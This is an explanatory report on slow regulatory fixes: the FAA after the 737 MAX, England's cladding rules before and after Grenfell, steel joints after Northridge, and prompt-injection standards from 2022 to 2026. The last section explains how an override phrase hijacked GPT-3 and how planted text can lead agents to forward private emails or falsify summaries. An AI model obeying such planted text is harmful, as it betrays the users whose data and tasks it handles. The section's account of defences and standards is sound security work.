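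In 2014, three years before the FAA certified the MAX, the NTSB asked the agency to give its certification engineers written guidance and training to ensure that manufacturers identified and justified every assumption in their assessments of new technology. The FAA provided that guidance ten years later in Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, which supports the rule.

### What remains unfinished

That circular is the main guidance on safety assessments in 2026. The accompanying regulation requires systems to give crews the information they need to correct an unsafe condition "in a timely manner", and to be designed to minimise crew errors. These provisions apply to new designs and some major changes to old ones, so aircraft already in service can still rely on older assessments.

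When the FAA published the rule, it was still working on Section 115 of the 2020 Act. It had also postponed new guidance for stability augmentation systems, the category that includes MCAS, because it was negotiating common guidance with foreign regulators. The FAA listed four NTSB recommendations that the rule addressed, which dated from 1999 to 2014 and included none of the seven from 2019.

The recommendation on methods for checking assumptions about pilots may be the hardest of the seven to carry out. Engineers can estimate a sensor's failure rate from its service record, but a crew's response is harder to predict because it depends on training, surprise and whatever else is happening in the cockpit. The NTSB thought that research since 2002 had probably produced better methods than those the joint study criticised, but was concerned that certification still did not require manufacturers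 to use them.

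## Combustible cladding and building regulations in Britain, 1991 to 2026

England's official guidance assessed cladding panels on tall buildings with two small laboratory tests, neither of which burned a whole wall. Boeing's rating of MCAS had a similar weakness, because it rested partly on a simulator test that left out most of the warnings a real crew would face. A government scientist reported in 1994 that the cladding tests were inadequate, and in 1999 a parliamentary committee recommended replacing them with full-scale testing. The small tests were still in the guidance on 14 June 2017, when fire spread through the cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people.

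Most of the evidence comes from the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire. In their final report, Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan (2024) set out what officials and ministers knew and how they explained their decisions. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, and many witnesses could not remember why they had acted as they did up to 30 years earlier.

### How fire climbs a wall, and what Class 0 measured

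Many concrete tower blocks have cladding that their owners added later to keep out damp and save heat. Builders fix insulation to the concrete, leave a gap for air to carry away moisture, and hang thin panels in front. Flames from a burning room come out of the window and heat the panels above. If those panels can burn, they ignite the next ones. Hot gas rises through the gap as in a chimney, and flames can travel a long way inside it, where firefighters' hoses can't reach them. Strips called cavity barriers should close the gap at intervals. The fire enters other flats through their windows, and burning droplets can start fires lower down.

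Grenfell's panels were a type of aluminium composite material (ACM) made of two thin aluminium sheets bonded to a core of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and burns fiercely.

Since 1985 the law has required, with small changes of wording, that external walls adequately resist the spread of fire. Approved Document B is the official guidance on how to comply. Builders may choose another method, but following the guidance counts in their favour in court, and many came to treat it as the rule itself. For tall buildings, it recommended cladding with a surface rated "Class 0". (The height threshold was 15 metres in 1985, 20 metres from 1992 and 18 metres from 2000.) A panel qualified if its surface was of limited combustibility, or if it passed two tests:

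- **Fire propagation:** A laboratory heated the face of a 225-millimetre square sample for 20 minutes and compared the temperature of the flue gases with that from an inert board. The sample's score could not exceed 12, with no more than 6 from the first stage.
- **Surface spread of flame:** The laboratory placed a longer sample at right angles to a hot panel and measured how far flames travelled sideways in ten minutes. The sample had to achieve Class 1, the best of four grades.

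Both tests were designed mainly for the walls and ceilings of rooms, and neither exposed the sample's edges. The aluminium in an ACM panel could shield the plastic, which melted and flowed away instead of igniting, so the panel scored well. Regulations in the 1970s had made clear that laboratories must test a bonded surface together with the material behind it, but the first edition of Approved Document B left this out. Anthony Burd, for many years a senior official working on the guidance, could not tell the inquiry why a standard for indoor linings applied to outside walls.

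A full-scale test, which became British Standard 8414 in 2002, uses a complete wall at least eight metres high, including its insulation, air gap and fixings. Technicians burn a stack of timber in an opening at the bottom. The wall fails if, within 15 minutes of the test's start, the temperature five metres above the opening rises by more than 600°C and stays that high for at least 30 seconds.

### Knowsley Heights, 1991

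On 5 April 1991 a fire started in a rubbish area at the foot of Knowsley Heights, an 11-storey block in Merseyside. By the time firefighters arrived, one whole side of the building was alight. Nobody died. The building's cladding was glass-reinforced plastic with a Class 0 rating, fitted three years earlier under a government-funded scheme that was putting similar panels on other blocks.

The Building Research Establishment (BRE), then a government laboratory, investigated and blamed the lack of cavity barriers. Its report did not discuss whether the panels could burn. Moore-Bick and colleagues think the investigators had assumed that a Class 0 panel was non-combustible, a mistake that BRE staff and officials repeated for years. The 1992 edition of Approved Document B strengthened the advice on barriers and recommended Class 0 on both faces of a panel. It also warned that combustible cladding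 might be dangerous in tall buildings even if its surface met the standard.

The housing department, whose name changed several times in this period, then paid BRE to burn ten full-scale cladding systems. Raymond Connolly, who ran the tests, used Class 0 plastic sheet in eight of them. In one test, flames reached the top of the nine-metre rig in 15 minutes. Connolly reported in 1994 that the tests for Class 0 did not accurately reflect the danger of a complete wall. He did not consider the matter urgent or think that a ban on combustible materials was necessary. He expected BRE to develop a full-scale test, which the department would then require.

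### Garnock Court and the committee's recommendation, 1999

The next major fire was on 11 June 1999 in Irvine, Scotland. It started in a fifth-floor flat in Garnock Court, a 14-storey block, and spread up the plastic cladding to the roof within 15 minutes. One resident died.

A House of Commons committee reported on 14 December, just over six months after the fire. It did not think that most cladding in use posed a serious threat, but said the government should not wait for a fire that killed many people before acting. It recommended that all cladding be either entirely non-combustible or proven safe in a full-scale test.

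The department made the full-scale test an alternative to Class 0, not a replacement for it, so a manufacturer whose panel would fail the full-scale test could rely on the easier Class 0 tests. Nick Raynsford, the minister responsible, replied in April 2000 that nobody had suggested during a recent review that the guidance was unsafe. He added that the department would consider strengthening the reference to full-scale testing once the method became a British Standard. It became one in December 2002, but the inquiry found no evidence that the department seriously considered the change. In the only written advice on the subject that survives, Raynsford's officials had not told him that the committee wanted cladding to be non-combustible unless it passed a full-scale test.

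The Garnock Court fire was also weaker evidence against Class 0 than it first appeared. BRE tested undamaged panels from the block in February 2000, and they burned so badly that they had almost certainly never met Class 0. The fire therefore resulted largely from a failure to follow the guidance. BRE told the local council this, but left it out of its report to the housing department. The inquiry thought the omission was probably deliberate, but could not establish who was responsible or why.

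### The 2001 tests and the word "filler"

In 2001 BRE began another series of tests for the department. It chose 11 products sold as Class 0, but only four achieved that rating. One of the four was an ACM panel with a polyethylene core, the type later used at Grenfell.

BRE also tested the ACM panel, which had met the official standard, under realistic conditions in a full-scale wall. The wall failed within three minutes by exceeding the external temperature limit. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig, and staff ended the test before six minutes.

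BRE's report of September 2002 said only that these matters "might require further consideration". It did not say that such panels were unsuitable for tall buildings, although two senior BRE scientists told the inquiry this had been clear to them. The department did not publish the results, warn the industry or find out how many buildings had the panels. Burd thought the general warning and the legal requirement were enough to keep the panels off tall buildings. His colleague Brian Martin also thought using them would break the law, but could not explain why the guidance appeared to allow it.

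Officials later tried to close part of this gap. In January 2005 fire climbed to the top of The Edge, a 19-storey block in Salford, within ten minutes. Its aluminium panels had polystyrene cores to stiffen them, so the cores arguably did not count as insulation. Martin's first draft of a new paragraph would have required insulation "or any other material" in ventilated cavities in the walls of tall buildings to be of limited combustibility. He and Burd decided that a blanket rule would exclude too many acceptable products. The final text, published in 2006, covered "any insulation product, filler material (not including gaskets, sealants and similar) etc."

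Martin and Burd said that "filler" was meant to include the core of a panel. Moore-Bick and colleagues found that an ordinary reader would not have understood it that way, especially under a heading about insulation. The officials had added the word after the public consultation, without the usual scrutiny, and did not announce it as a significant change. According to the inquiry, Martin did not explain the meaning to people in the industry until March 2016, when he told only a small group. The edition that introduced the word also dropped the warning that a Class 0 surface might not be enough.

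### Lakanal House and the coroner's letter, 2009 to 2017

On 3 July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, killed six people. It spread both up and down the building. BRE began an investigation for the department, but Martin ended it within four weeks, leaving the matter to the police and fire brigade. He told the inquiry that he had worried about spending too much of the budget on one fire.

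Later tests showed that panels from Lakanal House achieved only Class 3 for surface spread of flame, so they too fell short of the guidance. In December 2009 the London Fire Brigade asked the government to tell landlords to check their panels. The department sent councils a general reminder of the guidance instead.

The inquests ended on 28 March 2013. The coroner wrote to the Secretary of State, Eric Pickles, that Approved Document B was "a most difficult document to use" and recommended clearer guidance on fire spreading over outside walls. Pickles replied in May that a new edition was due in 2016 or 2017. Officials had advised a full review of the document and did not offer ministers the quicker option of revising only the section on walls. In 2015 they merged the work into a wider review of building regulations. By April 2016 they expected to finish revising the guidance in mid-2018.

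The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower, which included the ACM panels, finished in mid-2016. The fire of 14 June 2017 began in a fourth-floor kitchen just before one in the morning, 1,539 days after the coroner's letter.

### Why the guidance did not change

Knowsley Heights and the tests of 1994 and 2001 had shown that panels could meet the existing standard and still be dangerous. Garnock Court and Lakanal House had involved panels that did not meet it, so officials could fairly point to poor compliance in those cases. But poor compliance was also a reason to check other buildings, and Martin accepted that the department had concentrated on new standards and not concerned itself with existing walls.

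The inquiry's report gives considerable weight to deregulation. From January 2011, a department could introduce a new regulation only if it made a matching cut in existing regulation. The rule became "one in, two out" in 2013 and "one in, three out" in 2016. Officials said that the rule covered Approved Document B, and that even clarifying the document's wording would count as a cost because builders would have to learn the new wording.

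Former ministers disagreed. Pickles said it was "ludicrous" to think the policy applied to the Building Regulations and blamed officials for making political assumptions. James Wharton, a later junior minister, said that clarifying the guidance would have reduced regulation. Stephen Williams, who held the same brief before him, did not recall officials complaining of pressure. Moore-Bick and colleagues believed the officials, partly because Pickles himself had sought clearance under the policy for changes to the regulations and guidance. The department also conceded that the policy had left officials feeling unable to propose new rules. Nobody asked for an exemption, so it is impossible to know whether ministers would have granted one.

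Deregulation helps explain the slow response to the coroner, but it came too late to explain why the department kept Class 0 in 2000, shelved the ACM results in 2002 or wrote the "filler" paragraph in 2006. The way officials and BRE worked together better explains those decisions.

The department relied for much of its knowledge of fire rules on Martin, a former building control officer with no qualifications in fire engineering. From 1999 to 2008 he divided his time between BRE and the department, which made it harder for either to check the other's work. The inquiry found that his advice to ministers in 2013 made the coroner's concerns appear groundless, and that he had shown "an arrogance and a lack of respect" towards her. Martin said the department always took coroners' recommendations seriously, and he and his colleagues believed the 2006 edition had already dealt with some of her concerns.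 His superior, Bob Ledsome, accepted that Pickles should have had the option of a quicker, narrower review. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone in the department had knowingly ignored a serious danger when it failed to act on the 2001 tests.

BRE became a commercial organisation in 1997, and the department was an important customer. One of its contracts was to investigate real fires and report whether the rules were working. The budget of about £100,000 a year allowed roughly 15 minutes for most fires. BRE's final research reports from 2001 to 2015, including one that described the fire at The Edge, all contained the same paragraph confirming the "overall effectiveness" of the regulations. In 2012 the department told BRE not to recommend policy changes unless asked. BRE's staff maintained that their job was to supply the evidence and the department's was to decide what to do. This division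 of work was reasonable in principle but failed here because BRE did not say plainly how dangerous the panels were and officials did not ask.

Manufacturers' conduct better explains why builders trusted the products than why the guidance stayed the same. The inquiry found dishonesty in a few cases, mainly among makers of building products. Arconic, whose French subsidiary made Grenfell's panels, has denied selling an unsafe product or misleading anyone. The guidance stayed the same even though the department had known since 2002 that seven of 11 products had failed to achieve their advertised rating. The failures could have been due to misleading claims or inconsistent tests, but neither BRE nor the department contacted the manufacturers to find out.

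The UK government accepted responsibility in its formal response, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), and apologised for failing in its "fundamental duty" to keep the residents safe.

### Scotland's different rule

Scotland makes its own building rules and changed them after Garnock Court. Regulations in force from 1 May 2005, almost six years after the fire, required outside walls to inhibit the spread of fire. The accompanying guidance for tall blocks of flats called for cladding that was non-combustible or had passed a full-scale test. This was close to what the Commons committee had recommended for England in 1999.

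This change may explain why Scotland has not had a fire like Grenfell, but Scotland could also have avoided one by chance, because such fires are rare and it has about a tenth of England's population. There is some evidence that the change helped. In the weeks after Grenfell, Scottish councils reported finding none of the same panels on towers owned by councils or housing associations, although some were later found on private blocks in Glasgow.

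The 2005 rules also applied only to new work, and the safety of Scotland's older cladding is still largely unknown. The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Cladding Remediation Programme monthly management information* lists 920 applications likely to qualify for a publicly funded safety assessment at the end of January 2026, when only 16 assessments were complete. An application does not mean that a building is unsafe, and 16 assessments are too few to compare the two countries' older buildings properly. Still, the Scottish change shows that an official alternative to Class 0 was workable 12 years before Grenfell.

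### New rules and old walls since Grenfell

In late 2018, England banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres and in new work on existing buildings. Materials must meet one of the top two European fire classes, with some exemptions, and builders can no longer use a full-scale test as an alternative. In 2022 the government also banned metal composite panels with unmodified polyethylene cores on buildings of any height.

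The Building Safety Act, passed in April 2022, created stricter approval procedures for tall residential buildings and protected many leaseholders from the cost of repairs. In 2002, officials had expected to phase out the old national classes in three years, but some of the classes for how materials react to fire stayed in Approved Document B until March 2025.

| Step | Date | Time since Knowsley Heights |
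|---|---|---|
| First failure in service | 5 April 1991 | – |
| Cause known | 1994 | About 3 years |
| Remedy recommended | 14 December 1999 | 8 years 8 months |
| Rule adopted | 28 November 2018 | 27 years 7 months |
| Rule in force for new work | 21 December 2018 | 27 years 8 months |
| Unsafe cladding removed from existing buildings | Incomplete in 2026 | More than 35 years |

The ban came almost 19 years after the committee's recommendation but only 18 months after the Grenfell fire. The committee had recommended a less strict rule, which the department could probably have written at least as quickly as it wrote the ban.

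Existing buildings have taken the longest to make safe, as they did after Ronan Point and the Northridge earthquake in California. Owners have made the most progress on the aluminium composite material (ACM) panels used at Grenfell. By October 2025, work had started or finished on 498 of 513 high-rise buildings with unsafe ACM cladding systems, according to the housing ministry's monthly release, *Building Safety Remediation*.

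Progress on all types of unsafe cladding has been much slower. Loc (2026), in *Nearly half of unsafe cladding buildings await remediation*, reported that owners had finished work on 1,672 of 4,411 affected buildings over 11 metres, or 38 per cent, and that work had not started on 47 per cent. By the end of July the number of identified buildings had risen to 4,697, according to MHCLG's *Building Safety Remediation* (2026). The ministry, still looking for affected buildings nine years after the fire, estimated that it had found 64 to 81 per cent of those that would eventually need work, which implies a total of roughly 5,800 to 7,300.

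Inside Housing's *Data shows 18% rise in social housing blocks facing decade-long wait* found that 315 social housing blocks had no clear start date for repairs or would wait at least ten years. The stricter approval system has slowed repairs. Loc (2026), in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*, put the Building Safety Regulator's approval time at 33 weeks. Poor checking helped cause the problem, so careful checks are understandable, but residents remain at risk while they wait.

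On 14 October 2026 the government introduced a bill to make those responsible for buildings identify and fix unsafe cladding. Its main measures include penalties of up to £500,000 for failing to comply with a repair order, and powers for public bodies to do the work themselves (St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Great Britain*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in mid-November, when Apps (2026), in *Will the government’s new remediation bill actually work?*, complained that MPs were avoiding detailed questions about its trade-offs. The government expects every building over 11 metres with unsafe cladding to be repaired, or to have a clear completion date, by the end of 2029, so a building could meet that expectation while still having unsafe cladding.

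## Welded steel frames after the 1994 Northridge earthquake

The response to the Northridge earthquake is good evidence that building codes can change quickly, despite the examples of Ronan Point and the cladding fires. On 17 January 1994 an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 struck the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles. It killed about 60 people, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's summary, *Building Code Lessons From the 1994 Northridge Earthquake*. Inspectors found cracked joints in modern steel buildings that many engineers had thought almost immune to earthquake damage. Within eight months, code officials had withdrawn their approval of this type of joint for new buildings. But laboratory tests had shown the same weakness for about 20 years, and the new rule did not cover existing buildings that had the joint.

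### The approved joint

A steel moment frame resists sideways shaking through stiff joints between its beams and columns rather than through diagonal braces. Its beams are I-shaped, with two flat plates, called flanges, joined by an upright plate called the web. In the usual joint, workers welded both flanges directly to the column and bolted the web to a small plate on the column's face. Reis and Bonowitz, in *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, trace how this became the standard joint in California by the mid-1970s. Joints with bolted flanges cost about twice as much.

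Engineers valued the joint because they believed it was ductile, meaning it could bend permanently without breaking. Steel absorbs energy as it bends, so codes let engineers design a ductile frame with only a fraction of the strength it would need to withstand a strong earthquake without bending permanently. This is safe only if the joints bend without breaking. Engineers usually measure ductility by plastic rotation, the permanent angle through which the end of a beam can turn. They expected the joint to reach 0.015 to 0.02 radians, or about one degree.

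The Uniform Building Code, the model code for the western United States, favoured this welded joint. From 1961 it treated steel moment frames as the benchmark for ductility in tall buildings. The 1988 edition accepted the welded joint as adequate without further proof, but an engineer using a different joint had to design it for 125 per cent of the beam's strength. Hamburger, in *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames*, calls this a "penalty factor" on the alternatives.

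### Small specimens and early failures

In the late 1960s Egor Popov, California's leading researcher on steel joints, and a colleague tested 24 specimens with beams that were 8 inches deep and weighed 20 pounds per foot. The joints did very well, reaching rotations of 0.046 to 0.069 radians, but the two researchers warned against assuming that joints of other sizes would do the same.

Builders then moved to much larger beams because, as labour became more expensive, a few large, stiff joints were cheaper to make than many small ones. Before 1994 no laboratory had tested this joint with a beam deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot, but many of the beams with cracked joints were 30 or 36 inches deep and weighed up to 300 pounds per foot. The tests did not represent real use, as with the Mark 14 torpedo. Depth matters because the steel farthest from a beam's centre stretches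 most, so the same rotation puts more strain on the flanges of a deeper beam.

Even the smaller specimens often broke:

| Published | Specimens | Deepest beam | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 8 | 24 inches | Four of the five joints with bolted webs broke abruptly, though only after at least 0.02 radians |
| 1985 | 8 | 18 inches | Six failed in a brittle way, and only three exceeded 0.02 radians |
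| 1988 | 18 | 21 inches | Of eight joints typical of normal practice, only four exceeded 0.01 radians |
| 1993 | 8 | 24 inches | Only one reached 0.015 radians |

Most of the researchers still drew encouraging conclusions. The 1985 tests used half-size models of joints for a 47-storey tower in San Francisco, and the team concluded that the tests had confirmed the design. Researchers tended to blame failures on poor welding, often correctly. Welders unfamiliar with the process had made six of the 11 weakest specimens in the 1988 series. But if welders made the same mistakes on building sites, the failures were also a reason to doubt the joint itself.

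The researchers Engelhardt and Husain raised this possibility in 1991. A prominent welding expert replied that it was "wrong and very much out of line" to treat their flawed specimens as typical. Engelhardt and Husain published their full results (the last row of the table) a month before the earthquake and called for a careful review of design practice. Popov had also warned in the late 1980s that weld fractures were particularly dangerous, but in 1997 he told a trade magazine, "My flaw was that I wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were."

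Earlier earthquakes had given engineers little reason to doubt the welded joints, mainly because few modern steel frames had been through strong shaking and inspectors rarely uncovered the joints. Inspectors did find cracked welds in two unfinished Los Angeles towers after a 1971 earthquake, but the cause is still disputed. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, they found cracks like those of 1994 in at least one building near San Francisco. Hamburger writes that engineers did not understand the significance of these cracks or spread the news. The first failure in service therefore came in 1989 at the latest, almost five years before the code changed.

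The code's approval of the joint also discouraged engineers from doubting it. SAC Joint Venture's *SAC Phase 1 Analytical Studies of Building Performance* reports interviews with engineers, none of whom had expected brittle failures. A few had been somewhat sceptical of the joint but felt they had no basis for rejecting the code's assumption that it would bend.

### What inspectors found in 1994

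Welding contractors found the first cracks in unfinished buildings, where the steel was still exposed. According to Hamburger, an engineer opened a ceiling in Santa Clarita's city hall and a broken bolt fell on his head. Many other damaged buildings looked sound from the outside, and inspectors had to strip away finishes and fireproofing to find the cracks.

Most cracks began at the weld between the beam's bottom flange and the column. Several problems came together there:

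- **Stress:** The forces in the beam were greatest at the column, where the joint was also weakest.
- **Workmanship:** The welder often sat on top of the beam and had to interrupt each pass at the web, which left flaws near the middle of the weld.
- **Inspection:** A steel backing bar left beneath the weld hid many of these flaws.
- **Materials:** The most widely used weld metal in the West had only a quarter of the fracture resistance of other available materials, as the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported. Many beams were also stronger than their specification, so the weld could reach its limit before the beam bent.

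No steel moment frame collapsed, and the fractures caused no deaths or serious injuries. Early reports exaggerated the damage. In August 1994 the Los Angeles Times' *Stricter Rules Asked for Steel Frame Buildings* reported at least 110 cracked buildings. Inspectors were then counting small weld flaws as damage. These flaws made up about two thirds of the reported damage, and most experts now think they dated from construction. Reis and Bonowitz later examined records for 155 adequately inspected buildings and found that 65 had no damaged joints and only three had damage in more than half of their joints. Code officials acted on inflated figures, but the damage in the other 90 buildings and the laboratory record were enough to justify their decision.

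### From withdrawal to new standards

| Step | Date | Time since the earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles sets new welding requirements | 18 March 1994 | 60 days |
| Los Angeles County suspends the joint for new buildings | 25 July 1994 | 189 days |
| Emergency change to the Uniform Building Code | 14 September 1994 | 240 days |
| Interim federal guidelines | August 1995 | 1 year 7 months |
| National steel provisions require test data | April 1997 | 3 years 3 months |
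| Final recommendations for new buildings | June 2000 | 6 years 5 months |

Builders kept using the old joint through the spring of 1994 because the Los Angeles building department had neither the legal authority nor enough data to stop them. The city council gave the department emergency powers on 21 July, and the department suspended use of the joint on 1 August.

The September change to the model code replaced the approved joint with a requirement for tests. Engineers now had to bend specimens back and forth to show that their chosen joint would work. Officials could make this change quickly because they did not need to know how to fix the joint. But there was no agreed standard for passing, and a failed test could ruin a project's budget. Hamburger writes that the requirement effectively made new welded steel frames impractical. Many developers chose other kinds of structure.

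The SAC Joint Venture, a partnership of the Structural Engineers Association of California, the Applied Technology Council and a group of eight universities, took on the job of finding a replacement. FEMA paid for most of its $12 million research programme. In the first half of 1995 SAC tested full-size versions of the old joint, along with repairs and alternatives, and it published interim guidelines that August. The second phase included more than 120 full-scale tests of beam-to-column joints, as well as computer models and studies of welding and steel.

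Hamburger, Hooper and colleagues, in *Recommended Seismic Design Criteria for New Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, turned the results into a list of "prequalified" joints, which engineers could use within stated limits without testing them again for each building. The recommendations were not binding, but they led to major changes in the American Institute of Steel Construction's seismic provisions, AISC 341, and to two new standards, AISC 358 on prequalified joints and AWS D1.8 on welding for earthquake resistance.

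### The reduced beam section

The reduced beam section, one of the prequalified joints, weakens the beam a short distance from the column. Fabricators cut a shallow curve from each side of both flanges there, creating a shape engineers nicknamed the "dog bone". In a strong earthquake the beam bends at this narrowed section, where the steel is continuous and has no weld to break.

In an invented example, a weld can withstand a bending load of 90 units, so it breaks before the beam bends permanently at 100. If a fabricator trims the beam's flanges so that it bends at 75 units, the load at the weld might then be about 80, because the load is slightly higher nearer the column, and the weld survives. Steel hardens as it bends, so a real design needs some margin between the load at the weld and the load the weld can withstand.

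In the 1970s, a Luxembourg steelmaker patented a beam with trimmed flanges for use in earthquakes, but it never enforced the patent. A version of the remedy was therefore available about 20 years before American engineers saw a need for it.

### Why the code changed quickly

Researchers could blame a broken specimen on one bad welder, but that explanation was much less convincing when cracks appeared in many buildings across a whole city. By the summer of 1994, early laboratory tests were already suggesting that simple repairs might leave a joint no better than before.

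The people who found the problem also had close ties to those who wrote the rules. Since 1961 the Uniform Building Code had taken its earthquake provisions from the Structural Engineers Association of California, whose volunteer members wrote them. The association then became a partner in SAC, so research findings had a short route into the code.

The steel industry had paid for much of the research behind the joint, and Reis and Bonowitz hold engineers, researchers, officials and industry jointly responsible for overlooking the earlier failures. The closeness of these groups could have caused delay, as happened when the Bureau of Ordnance judged complaints about its own torpedo. After the earthquake, though, owners, contractors and university researchers could see the cracks themselves by removing the fireproofing, whereas the Navy's captains had no laboratory for testing torpedoes.

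The code change also applied only to new construction, so it cost the owners of existing buildings nothing. Los Angeles dealt with their buildings in a separate ordinance, which took longer and met much more resistance.

### Buildings with the old joint

In the summer of 1994 the Los Angeles building department drafted an ordinance that would have made owners inspect and repair every steel moment frame in the city. To win political support, the department limited the ordinance to areas where inspectors had already found serious damage. It estimated that this cut the number of buildings covered from about 1,000 to 300. Under pressure from owners, it then exempted about 30 residential buildings, and it later allowed more time for the work. The council passed the ordinance on 22 February 1995, 401 days after the Northridge earthquake and about a month after another earthquake had devastated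 Kobe, Japan.

The owners had reasonable objections. Their buildings were in use, inspections were expensive, and there was no proven repair. An owner who found cracks might have had to wait months to learn what to do about them. Costs rose as the work went on, and in 1997 the council approved a $200 million bond issue to lend owners money for repairs.

The ordinance did not cover downtown Los Angeles, where many of the tallest steel frames stand. The shaking was lighter there, but few people had looked for damage. By May 1998 the city had records of about 230 inspected buildings. The ordinance required owners to repair cracked joints, but not to replace sound ones of the same design, so a building could comply and still be vulnerable in the next earthquake.

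Rules elsewhere were inconsistent. As of April 2000, Burbank had ordered inspections of ten buildings and required owners to restore them only to their condition before the earthquake. Santa Monica had a stricter rule requiring buildings to meet the latest federal guidelines, but had so far applied it only when owners sought permits for other work. Glendale and Beverly Hills required no inspections, and neither did any city in the San Francisco Bay Area, despite the damage there in 1989.

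SAC also published methods for evaluating and strengthening existing frames in 2000, and FEMA's *A Policy Guide to Steel Moment-Frame Construction* (2000) informed owners and officials of the risk. Neither document required anyone to act. In most of these cities, an owner could still keep joints that the model code had stopped approving for new buildings more than five years earlier.

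## Prompt injection and AI security standards, 2022 to 2026

After the Northridge earthquake, code officials stopped approving the faulty steel joint before anyone knew how to fix it. Prompt injection, in which an AI model mistakes text it reads for instructions, still has no complete fix. A programmer named the problem in September 2022, and standards bodies have described it in growing detail since. A European standard adopted in December 2025 requires, in general terms, that developers defend against such attacks, but neither it nor the main American documents set a test for prompt injection that a product could fail.

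### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page or email the model reads. The model predicts the next token from everything that came before. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, explains that nothing in this process separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to give their own instructions more weight than a document's, but this only makes mistakes less likely.

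The first widely shared example of prompt injection was harmless. A developer can build a translation service by putting an instruction to translate into French before the user's text. In September 2022, Riley Goodside told the model GPT-3 to ignore that instruction and reply with a joke phrase, and it did. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, but it still replied with the joke phrase.

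In Goodside's example, the user supplied the misleading text. The more serious form is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party puts the text somewhere the model will later read it, such as a web page or an email. The user may never see the text and is often the victim. The danger is greater with AI agents because they can act on what they read. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), researchers have shown that such attacks can make a model give false summaries, forward private emails or carry out a different task from the one the user requested.

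Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection after the language used to query them. A website might build a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types in the username box. A visitor who types part of a command can then get the database to run it. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a gap for the username and sends the username separately, so the database can only treat what the visitor typed as a value.

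In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped that AI companies would offer separate inputs for instructions and data. One version of GPT-3 already had both inputs, but it still followed instructions in the data. By April 2023, Willison thought this fix would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models are built. Separate inputs don't help if the model processes both in the same way.

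### Naming the problem, 2022 to 2025

Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. Four days later, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks but had no idea how to reliably beat this one. The cause was therefore known, at least in outline, within days. In most of the historical cases, investigators needed a disaster or a long series of tests to learn that much.

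Early in 2023, researchers showed that attackers could hide instructions in web pages and other material that a model retrieves, without using the product themselves. That April, Willison described a partial defence that uses two models. The model that can use tools never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a second model without tools. An ordinary program passes results between them, so a malicious email can mislead the second model without gaining control of the first.

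OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, issued its first list for language models in August 2023 and ranked prompt injection first. The list includes advice for developers on prevention, but it isn't a standard that a product can pass or fail.

NIST followed with *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), which classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. A security researcher quoted by SecurityWeek praised its coverage of the different forms of prompt injection and said the problem clearly remained unsolved. The second edition, published in March 2025, added more on agents. Vassilev and colleagues intend it to give the writers of later standards a common language.

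The 2025 edition lists many defences, including training, filters and ways of marking untrusted text, but requires none of them. NIST concludes that current defences do not fully protect against every technique. It therefore says that designers "may" assume some attacks will succeed and build systems that limit the damage, for example by using several models with different permissions. Willison had described a similar approach almost two years earlier. The 2025 edition provides the clearest date for when a body with some standing recommended a remedy, though the recommendation is weak and the remedy only partial.

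| Document | Date | Time since the naming | Names prompt injection | Requires a defence | Sets a test that can be failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list | August 2023 | 10 months | Yes | No | No |
| NIST taxonomy, first edition | January 2024 | 1 year 3 months | Yes | No | No |
| NIST taxonomy, second edition | March 2025 | 2 years 6 months | Yes | No | No |
| ETSI European Standard | December 2025 | 3 years 2 months | In the introduction | In general terms | No |
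| NIST security controls for agents | Unfinished in October 2026 | More than 4 years | – | – | – |

### What the European standard requires

ETSI is one of three organisations the European Union recognises as standards bodies. On 23 April 2025, it announced a technical specification on AI security, in which ETSI (2025) counted 13 core principles and 72 more detailed ones. The specification built on guidance from the British government and the NCSC. ETSI then began the procedure for making it a European Standard. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), national standards bodies from more than 30 countries collect comments as part of this procedure. That took three months, and ETSI adopted the standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

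The standard is voluntary, and being a European Standard does not by itself make it a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act. But it goes further than the NIST taxonomy because many of its provisions are requirements, which ETSI marks with "shall", rather than recommendations, which it marks with "should".

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) names indirect prompt injection in its introduction, as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software. None of the numbered provisions mentions it. The provision on analysing threats gives three other attacks as examples: data poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data, and two methods of extracting information about that data. The omission is odd, given that prompt injection had been first on OWASP's list for more than two years. Several provisions still cover it indirectly:

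- **Resistance:** Developers and operators must design systems to "withstand" adversarial attacks, a term that includes inputs crafted to make a model misbehave.
- **Permissions:** A system may have only the access to other systems and data that it needs in order to function, and someone must assess the risks of that access.
- **Testing:** Developers must test every system they release as part of a security assessment. The standard recommends independent testers but does not require them.
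- **Disclosure:** Developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators must tell users.

The standard requires products to withstand attacks but sets no threshold, so it is unclear whether a product that resists 99 attacks out of 100 complies. It also sets no pass mark for the security tests, so a developer could run them, get poor results and still meet the testing requirement. A separate ETSI document on how to assess compliance was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

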